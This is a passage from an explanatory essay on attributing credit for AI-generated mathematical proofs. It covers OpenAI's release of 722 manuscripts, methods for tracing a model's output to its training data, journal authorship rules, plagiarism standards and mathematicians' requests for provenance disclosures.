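Full logs would be much easier to audit than they were for Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, compared with about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Even the upper estimate is about 6,500 times smaller. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons to keep the model's raw reasoning private, because competitors could train on it. If the agents had search and browsing tools, OpenAI could still publish their searches and a list of the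 pages each agent opened without revealing how the model reasons.

OpenAI's October release was more open than its August one about how many problems the model had attempted. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, the company reported that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it released results on roughly 9% of them. A low success rate is relevant to credit as well as ability, because the problems an agent solves may tend to be those for which most of the pieces were already in print, as many of DeepMind's were. A list of the failed problems would let mathematicians check this.

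The prompts and logs would be especially helpful for the 78 problems that the model settled with a counterexample, because a counterexample may contain as few clues to its origin as Claude's elliptic curves did.

Some manuscripts separate new work from existing work. The best-known result is about the zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. A specialist who reads this description knows which earlier methods to look for in the references. A model can write such a description for every result, and people can check it against the literature.

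If each of the 722 manuscripts has ten important steps and a specialist needs half an hour to look for the origin of each step, checking them all would take about 3,600 hours. The real figure could be much higher, since few people know the literature behind more than a handful of the papers. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to determine which proofs contain new ideas and which mostly combine existing techniques.

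Outsiders also can't run the model without access to a suspected source to see how often it still proposes a disputed step. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the advisory group had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed other recommendations but not this one. It argued it needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for science, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. A release would also help outsiders check provenance, if OpenAI kept that exact version available.

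### Corrections after the release

OpenAI corrected mathematical errors quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew the three on October 7 because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues write that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level.

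OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file in the repository. The same file would be a good place to record missing citations, with the date, the earlier paper and the step it contains. Readers could then see which omissions the company had fixed and how long that took. Missing citations will probably take longer to find than sign errors, which a program or any careful reader can find.

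Omissions can also spread as the sign error did. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers. If one of these papers doesn't credit earlier work, later authors will probably credit the machine-made paper for the older idea. Correcting the first paper won't correct the others, so whoever maintains the repository would need to follow the citations and fix each affected paper.

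## Tracing a result back to training data

Even if a complete run log shows that no agent opened a paper, the model may have learned the paper's method in training. Reyes, the invented mathematician, wrote "damp every third layer" in an unpublished draft. If a later model's proof uses the same trick, the company can search the model's training set for the draft. If neither the draft nor a copy is there, the model can't have learned the trick from it directly. If the draft is there, the company still doesn't know whether the model needed it, because the training set may contain billions of other documents, some of which may suggest the same trick.

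The main methods for investigating such a connection need different materials, and a positive result means something different for each.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | The output and the training set | Both contain the same words |
| Membership inference | The suspected text and access to the model | The model has probably seen this text or a similar one |
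| Influence estimation | The output, the training set and the model's internal numbers | The text probably made the output more likely |
| Planted text | A mark added before training, and access to the model | The model learned from the marked text |
| Retraining without the text | The training set and enough computing power for another run | The output depends on the text |

### Matching the exact words

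OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that searches a model's full training data for pieces of the model's answer. It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data is public. One of these models has training data of 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

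The search is fast because the software sorts the training data in advance. It lists every position in the data, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the data contains "damp every third layer to smooth the force," and a model writes "damp every third layer of the flow." The model's phrase would come just before the training sentence in the list, because "of" comes before "to." The longest match for a phrase is always with one of its two neighbors in the list, so the software can find "damp every third layer" without reading the rest of the data.

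OLMoTrace then works through five steps:

1. From each word in the answer, it finds the longest stretch of text that also appears in the training data, and drops stretches that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the stretches that are most unusual, judging by their length and the rarity of their words. An answer of 450 tokens has at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
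5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the user's prompt and the whole answer.

The user sees the answer with the matching text highlighted, next to the documents that contain it. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model's short biography of Celine Dion matches training text at "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and several other places. This is a good way to find passages a model has memorized.

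A match between a model's output and a training document doesn't show that the model got the words from that document. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solves a competition problem and writes out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The same line appears in the training data, but many people would write it that way. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

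This search cannot find a paraphrased idea. If the model writes "weaken one layer in three," that wording shares no useful stretch of text with Reyes's draft. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a milder version of the problem by renaming variables and functions in code, so that each new name interrupted a match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point scale for how near the top the true source ranked. It scored higher than that method on 7-token passages, which seldom contained a renamed item.

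### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data by looking at how the model responds to it. The basic version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, p₂ the second, and so on. If the model gives every token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the investigator sets a threshold and concludes that the model was trained on any text whose loss is below it.

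A model may have a very low loss on an easily predicted text, such as a standard copyright notice, without having seen that particular copy. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which researchers train with and without the text to learn what loss to expect in each case.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one; guessing gives 0.5. When each text appeared once in training, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.55. Repetition made texts easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all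 of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. A draft that Reyes pasted into dozens of sessions might therefore be easier to detect than one she pasted once.

Outsiders need membership inference tests because, unlike a developer with its training set, they can't search for the text directly. They can rarely train reference models either. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes their usual position, in which they have a single deployed model and only its loss or confidence on the text.

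### The O'Reilly books

An outsider can also give the model a multiple-choice test. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) did this with 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books by the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. For each paragraph, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases, and an OpenAI model had to pick the original. One original begins "Learn with a community," and its paraphrases begin "Connect with fellow learners," "Join a learning group" and "Engage in collaborative learning." The researchers asked each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, in case a model tended to pick a particular letter.

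A high score alone doesn't show that a model was trained on a book, because capable models can often tell human writing from a paraphrase. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time in books published after its training data ended, compared with 31% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared each model's scores on books published before and after its cutoff date. The table gives the AUC for separating the two groups of books.

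| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Only GPT-4o's result on paywalled text was clearly better than chance. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the comparison included only 24 books, five of them from after the cutoff.

The main confounder is time, because books from 2020 and 2024 differ in subject and style. Hayes and colleagues warn that splitting texts by date has produced misleadingly good results in earlier studies. Rosenblat and colleagues checked for this by pretending that the cutoff was earlier. The AUC for single paragraphs was between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.64 at the real cutoff, which is some evidence that GPT-4o recognized the books themselves. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed almost no recognition, but a smaller model may memorize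 less.

Two of the five "unseen" books had also been partly available before the cutoff, through a program that sells early drafts. Counting them as unseen probably made the result look weaker, since leaving out one of them raised GPT-4o's AUC on all text from 0.79 to 0.86. The gap between paywalled and free text is less convincing. It disappeared when the researchers compared neighboring passages on either side of the paywall, so it may come from differences between chapter openings and the rest of the text.

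Even if GPT-4o's training data included text from the books, that text may not have come from a pirated copy. Excerpts could have come from other websites or from users who pasted them into a chat. One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive and has an interest in the answer.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise a more general objection. To prove that a model was trained on a text, an accuser has to show that the test seldom gives a positive result for a model that wasn't. That would require versions of the same model trained without the text, which outsiders can't produce. Testing the model on books published later is a poor substitute because those books differ in other ways. An author's unpublished drafts are also a poor substitute, because other people quote and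 discuss the published version, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

Similar texts are a particular worry for Reyes. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistook close neighbors of training texts for training texts. If the model was trained on a colleague's lecture notes describing her trick, a test might wrongly indicate that it was trained on her draft. Her trick is also short, and in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), tests worked best on collections of documents and never on single sentences.

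### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again, without actually doing so. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, discuss them as a possible way to recognize people whose data models use without credit. The standard formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give it in *Under the Influence*, is

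influence = g_outputᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_document

The first factor, g_output, is the gradient of the output's loss. It gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, increases. The last factor, g_document, is the gradient of the training document's loss.

H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. If the loss curves sharply for a parameter, even a small change to it would noticeably raise the loss on the rest of the training data, so a single document can't move it far. Multiplying the document's pull on the parameters by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far they would shift without that document.

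Suppose a model has only two parameters, which don't interact. The output's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. H⁻¹ then divides the first number in a document's gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Document | Gradient | After multiplying by H⁻¹ | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
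| B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| C | (1, −2) | (0.25, −2) | 2 × 0.25 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5 |

Documents A and B made the output more likely, and C made it less likely. Without the Hessian, A would have ranked first, with a score of 8 to B's 3. The Hessian lowers A's score because A affects a parameter that the other documents constrain. Dividing a document's score by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in the output's loss if that document were removed. With 1,000 documents, removing B would raise the loss by 0.003.

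For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train language models that far.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to fairly large models. In 2023, Anthropic used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the patterns of influence became more abstract as the models grew. In January 2026, Li, Le and colleagues reported results in *LoRIF* for a model with 70 billion parameters, the largest so far to their knowledge. But they searched only 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and cut each one to 512 tokens. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* covered an entire pretraining set of more than 160 billion tokens,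 though for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The main obstacle to searching a full pretraining set for a much larger model is the amount of computation required. Li and colleagues note that calculating the gradients for a full training set can take about as much computation as training the model.

The estimates can also be quite inaccurate. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods' estimates with the results of retraining a small model, GPT-2, 400 times. A perfect method would have a rank correlation of 1 with those results. EK-FAC, a standard approximation, reached 0.26, and TrackStar, the method behind the 160-billion-token search, reached 0.18. MAGIC, which works backwards through the entire training run, reached 0.98, but it requires saved states from throughout training, which a developer may have but outsiders usually don't. *Bergson* tested MAGIC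 only on fine-tuning, so its accuracy on a large model's full training is unknown.

Similar wording is an even worse guide to which training texts influenced a result. *STRIDE* (2026) trained models on 256 different subsets of their data to measure the effects of different texts. For the largest model, with 1.38 billion parameters, scores based on shared words had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true effects. So a document that resembles a model's proof may have contributed little to it.

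Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the source of a fact. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as those mentioning both Paris and France. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both items in the fact. With one common approximation, 66% mentioned only one of them, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

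A party to a dispute could also pick whichever method supports its case, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges. An auditor should therefore choose the methods before seeing any results, and report the results from all of them.

### Planting a mark in advance

An author can make a later test much more reliable by adding something to the text before anyone trains on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random number. Suppose Reyes picks a nine-digit number at random and puts it in her draft. Later, an investigator compares the model's loss on her number with its loss on 9,999 other random numbers. If the model never saw the draft, her number has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the lowest loss. More generally,

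chance of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of candidates and the investigator accuses the developer if the real number ranks among the best k. This works without retraining because Reyes chose the number at random, so nothing else about it should make it easier to predict.

Other marks can survive more processing. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted plausible facts about things that don't exist. Their models could still answer questions about these facts after further training, so the researchers could check for them without seeing any probabilities. The test in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) kept an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing. Watermarks, faint statistical patterns in the choice of words, can also leave traces in a model trained on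 watermarked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports reliable detection when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, but one mathematician's drafts would be a far smaller share.

A random number is a better mark for a mathematical draft than a false fact, which could mislead colleagues. Neither helps with papers already in circulation, such as Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper. A mark also shows only that the model learned from the draft, not that its proof used the draft.

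### Retraining without the document

The cleanest test is to delete the draft and any copies from the training data, train the model again with the same settings, and give both models the same problem many times. If the original model used Reyes's trick in 30 of 100 attempts and the new one in 2, the draft probably caused the difference. But two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, so the developer should repeat the training several times.

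Retraining a model without the draft is usually too expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check influence estimates by retraining, with models trained on roughly 100 million tokens at most, a tiny amount by current standards. If the draft entered late in training, a developer could save money by restarting from a version of the model saved before then and repeating only the last stage.

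Retraining can also miss a document's contribution when other documents contain the same idea. If five papers explain a trick, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model wouldn't have learned the trick if all five were missing. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts they considered well supported, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still knew about 60% of them. So when removing a document has no effect, that doesn't show that the model discovered the idea on its own.

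### From sentences to ideas

Ideas are harder to trace than sentences because software can search for a sentence's exact words, while an idea can appear in any wording or notation, with its parts spread across several documents. Influence functions have the same problem because they usually start from the loss on particular words. For a proof that uses Reyes's trick, they might rank other texts about fluids in a similar style highest, rather than the source of the trick.

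Starting from the idea itself may work better. Quirke and colleagues describe a way to trace behavior that has no fixed wording. The model produces many answers, a second model scores each one for the behavior, and the software estimates which training examples raised the score. In Reyes's case, the second model would score whether each proof damps every third layer. In 2025, Jaburi and others used this approach to find training data behind a model's harmful behavior, and removing that data reduced the behavior. It is not yet known whether the approach would also work for a step in a proof.

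De-identification can make a later search harder. If the company replaces Reyes's name with "[name]," a search for "Reyes" finds nothing, and each replacement breaks a long match into shorter ones, as a renamed variable does in code. De-identification software might also delete a planted nine-digit number because it looks like an account number. A search for a distinctive passage would also fail if the company had reworded the draft or turned it into practice problems.

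Influence estimation works without names, so it could still identify the draft as important. To know whom to credit, the company would need a separate, restricted record of which account each document came from, and keeping one would somewhat reduce privacy. Without that record, the company may only be able to say, as OpenAI did in September, that it can't rule out an indirect effect from de-identified data.

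### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can run OLMoTrace on models whose training data is public, but the data for most leading models isn't. With a closed model, they can look for planted marks or try a membership test, though how much they can learn depends partly on what the company lets them see. Rosenblat and colleagues chose OpenAI's models because the company's service at the time reported probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens.

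People tracing a result can also try to make the model reproduce a long passage. Zhang and colleagues accept a successful reproduction as sound evidence that the model was trained on the passage, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long text word for word by chance. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* (2026) describes researchers who obtained near-verbatim text from published books this way. The test is much less useful for tracing ideas, because a model can use a method without being able to reproduce the paper that introduced it.

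All of these tests require access to the model. OpenAI had not released the models behind its ten August results and its Navier–Stokes proof when it announced the results, so Miller, Thom and Buckmaster couldn't have run even a multiple-choice test on those models.

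## Authorship, citation and responsibility when a machine writes the paper

Outsiders can rarely trace the ideas in a machine-made proof to their sources, so credit depends mostly on the people who publish the proof. Journals, preprint servers and conferences hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper, even if an AI system did most of the research.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

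After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several journal papers named it as a coauthor. Most publishers and journals have since banned AI authors, according to Resnik and colleagues. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, explained in 2023 that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

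The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A research agent could arguably meet the first two, but not the last two. The committee also expects human authors to be able to state that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in anything that AI produced.

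arXiv, the preprint server that most mathematicians use, announced a similar policy in January 2023. Authors must report significant use of text-generating AI and may not list it as an author. They take full responsibility for the contents, including any plagiarized passages and incorrect references.

Machine-learning conferences differ mainly on disclosure. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose any use of language models. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to describe their use of a model only if it was an important part of the method, and exempted editing. Both conferences hold authors responsible for the whole paper.

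The norms in *AI and authorship* require authors to name the tool, its version and provider, the dates of use and the tasks it performed. Authors must also verify the citations and make sure there is no plagiarism or misattribution. These rules are clearer about who is responsible for a missing citation than about how thoroughly authors must search for earlier work.

### The case for naming the system

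Resnik and colleagues defend the ban even for agents that work almost independently. They argue that authors must be able to answer for their work, because someone has to explain and correct it if it is wrong. A person is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it and are a moral agent, meaning that they understand such duties and are motivated to fulfill them. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, although a parent who failed to supervise the child may be. Current research agents are in a similar position to the child, because they can leave out a citation without understanding the duty to cite.

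Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency. But a practical argument for the ban doesn't depend on this debate. An agent loses nothing if a journal retracts its paper, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a complaint arrives.

The best reason to name the system is honesty. Suppose an agent proves a theorem and writes the paper, and a mathematician suggests two small changes. The mathematician hasn't contributed enough to be an author, and the journal won't accept the agent as one. If the mathematician signs anyway, readers will credit them with a discovery they didn't make. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would therefore let authors name AI systems while people remain answerable for the text. Journals already accept some authors who can't answer questions, such as scientists who die before publication.

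Resnik and colleagues reply that people should do more of the research from the start, so that they qualify as authors. If they haven't, they can still audit the data or reproduce an experiment. This is sensible advice for a laboratory planning a project, but it doesn't help much with a proof that already exists, because checking the proof later doesn't change who found it.

A better answer is to separate credit from accountability. People sign the paper because they can answer for it, and a prominent statement describes what the agent did. Readers learn more from "the model found the proof of Theorem 2" than from a model's name in a list of authors. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, so others can link its errors across papers. But neither a tracking number nor a place on the author list would credit the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the agent used.

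### Three ways to sign a machine's proof

OpenAI put only its corporate name, "OPENAI," on the manuscript of its ten August results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on a technology company's website, reports that the abstract attributes the work to "an internal OpenAI model." Data files released with the proofs identify the model as Astra and give their review status as "agent-reviewed."

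When a company signs a paper, readers know which organization should correct it but not which person, if any, understands each proof. According to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians have long expected authors to understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for the content. AGMAI is the independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study that OpenAI consulted before its October release. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, similarly says that if a paper doesn't assign separate roles, its authors should collectively understand it in detail, and that neither formal proofs nor AI checks replace that responsibility.

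OpenAI said it named no people because claiming human authorship of a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how the proof came about. This is a good reason not to claim the discovery, but people can sign a paper without claiming it.

Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, did so in November when they signed *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, such as the cables that join a group of towns. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method whose average running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relied on random choices. The new method is just as fast and makes no random choices.

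According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

This seems the best of the three practices because readers learn who found the ideas and have three people to ask about them. The authors' work also deserves credit. Harvard CMSA regards turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution.

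However, the disclosure can get lost when other people cite the paper. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) lists it under the three authors' names, as usual, so someone who reads only the reference would assume the ideas were theirs. "Entirely generated by AI" also doesn't mean the ideas are original. Astra could have combined methods from earlier papers, which Khanna, Putterman and Song would still need to find and cite.

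### Can a machine plagiarize?

A machine-written paper can contain someone's idea without credit, but misconduct rules also depend on a state of mind and were written with people in mind. A misconduct case would therefore have to be against the people who ran the agent or published its paper.

The US federal regulation requires both a significant departure from accepted practice in the field and intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk, such as the risk of plagiarism, so ordinary carelessness, or negligence, isn't enough. The regulation doesn't cover OpenAI's mathematics, but its test is still useful for judging an omission.

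| What the people who published the paper did | Likely result under the US test |
|---|---|
| Knew the earlier paper and presented its idea as new | Intentional or knowing, so possibly misconduct |
| Knew that models often omit sources and didn't check | Reckless, so possibly misconduct |
| Searched, but missed a paper that a careful search would have found | Negligent, so not misconduct |
| Searched carefully and missed an obscure lemma | Honest error, so not misconduct |

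In all four cases they owe a correction once they learn of the earlier paper.

Resnik and colleagues argue that anyone who uses AI to conduct research without reviewing the output is reckless. They acknowledge that holding people responsible for an agent's plagiarism may seem harsh, since universities don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But unlike a student, an agent can't be held to account, so if the person using it isn't responsible, nobody is. They add that a charge of recklessness on these grounds would be unprecedented and that institutions would need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

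The same argument could apply to a company that publishes without a competent literature check. By August 2026, OpenAI almost certainly knew of the risk. The Leiden Declaration had warned of it in June, and OpenAI mentioned the declaration's signers in its August announcement. A check would also have taken little effort, since Miller found the missing 2016 paper with a single search.

But OpenAI did credit some earlier work. Its manuscript named the two theorems behind the non-sofic group and the 2020 conjecture on sphere packing. noze reports that the chapter on another problem, Connes's rigidity conjecture, mentions concurrent work by Shuoxing Zhou. The files also name two earlier Lean projects that OpenAI built on and record that it contacted their authors. The missing reference to Cohn and Miller therefore looks more like negligence than recklessness. A company that received several such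 complaints and kept publishing without searching the literature for the main steps would have a much weaker defense.

Another defense is that human authors often omit citations too, and correct them when someone complains. This is fair for a single paper, but at the same rate of omission, a large release leaves far more people uncredited at once. If one paper in ten lacked an important citation, a rate invented for illustration, a mathematician who writes three papers a year would publish such a paper about every three years. A release of 722 manuscripts would include about 72 of them in a day.

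Corrections also depend on someone noticing the missing citation. A journal's referees often know the earlier work and can ask for a citation before publication, but OpenAI released its manuscripts without waiting for journal review. It is therefore reasonable to expect more checking from a company that publishes hundreds of proofs than from one mathematician. AGMAI proposes a workable standard, which is that labs must do the best they can with current models, even if those models can't match the attribution expected of mathematicians. A competent check would at least search for each main step of a proof as well as the final theorem.

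### Why copyright seldom helps

US copyright law protects a paper's wording but not its ideas, methods or discoveries. Cohn and Miller couldn't use it to stop someone from applying their method and describing it in new words. If a model reproduced pages of their text, the copyright holder might have a case. But that holder is often the publisher, which may care more about a license fee than a citation, and a fee wouldn't give the authors scholarly credit.

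Copyright and patent law also provide no way to make the system an author. Resnik and colleagues note that US authorities have refused to grant copyrights or patents to AI systems, and courts have so far upheld those decisions. A company can count as the author of work it hires people to create, but not as the inventor on a patent.

### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that people should keep both the credit and the responsibility. It states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result." It holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of a paper and for the "completeness and accuracy" of its citations. This goes further than OpenAI's promise to take responsibility for correctness. The declaration also says that companies working with mathematicians should follow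 the same standards, including the duty to search for the sources behind a result.

The declaration has more than 4,400 signatories. One critic, profbachman, objects in a piece titled *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration tries to preserve the culture of mathematics more than its values, and would rather see mathematicians develop new expectations for attribution. Some customs may need to change, such as how much credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. But it is hard to see why a mathematician should lose credit for an idea because a machine reused it.

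On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions." They didn't accuse a particular company of plagiarism or make specific demands. Their main concern was that producing answers ever faster could damage the human understanding that mathematicians build by talking, teaching and simplifying proofs.

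Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed that statement within a week. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expected the objections to age badly and argued that it may take a village of mathematicians to understand an AI's output, as it does for some human mathematics. That may be true, but those mathematicians would then also have to do much of the citation work that companies leave undone.

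The letter led indirectly to more detailed requests. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the letter, and Timothy Gowers, who didn't. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they may say, apart from confidentiality requirements. OpenAI had reported that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and AGMAI's first task was to advise on how to release the solutions. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies.

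In its recommendations of September 29, AGMAI distinguished papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands from those that nobody understands yet. For the first kind, the mathematician should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. The paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song is of this kind. For the second kind, AGMAI made the requests in the table. OpenAI answered a week later in its October announcement and the files it released.

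| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Declined |
| Search for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, preferably with public comments | Used its own GitHub repository, with a protocol for revisions, and said it was exploring alternatives |
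| Name the model and publish the prompts for each result | Called it "an internal frontier model" and gave prompts for 10 of 372 results |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Publish the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimated the computing, on average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Explain how the lab chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on attempted problems |
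| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI accepted the requests about computing and about failed attempts more fully than those about sources and prompts. The promise of better citations is welcome, but it leaves the October papers to be corrected later. Google DeepMind had already done better, on a smaller scale, in its study of Erdős problems.

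Some mathematicians consider any such release unacceptable. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) argues in its *Statements* (2026) that OpenAI ignored the group's central request, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. The criticism that OpenAI ignored the request fairly describes the first row in the table, but OpenAI followed several of the other recommendations at least in part.

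OpenAI also seems to have disclosed less in November. That month it added to its repository a paper disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow between two corners of a many-dimensional shape. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the company hadn't disclosed the computing time, the task it gave the model or how much people steered the work. AGMAI had requested these details two months earlier.

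### Citing sources consulted as well as sources used

An agent's run log records which pages it opened, so a company could publish a list of them with little effort. Miller could then have checked whether OpenAI's model had opened the 2016 paper. The list would also help when an agent read about an idea early in the run but left its source out of a later summary.

If an agent opens 3,000 pages and uses 40 of them, citing them all in the reference list would make the important papers hard to find and inflate the citation counts of the rest. The list of consulted pages therefore belongs in a separate file. Most of the work would fall to readers who search that file, though publishing it might reveal something about how the company's agents work. The file would not include papers that the model learned from only in training.

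AGMAI and Harvard CMSA also differ somewhat on which paper to cite for an idea. AGMAI wants labs to cite the paper that introduced it. Harvard CMSA recommends that papers using a result cite whatever will help the reader most, which may be a newer and clearer explanation. Authors can easily cite both. If they cite only the clearest version, and a machine wrote it, credit may gradually move from the person who had the idea to the machine.

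### A provenance statement

In a provenance statement, authors describe where a paper's ideas came from and how they checked this. Recent computer science papers already include short versions. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) states that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and verified the originality of all the content, including the references. It doesn't describe how they checked originality, which a reader would most want to know.

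*Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) has a more useful statement. It lists what each of three models did in each section and the months in which the authors used them. The authors compared every cited result with the original source. They also mention concurrent work that reached matching results with different techniques.

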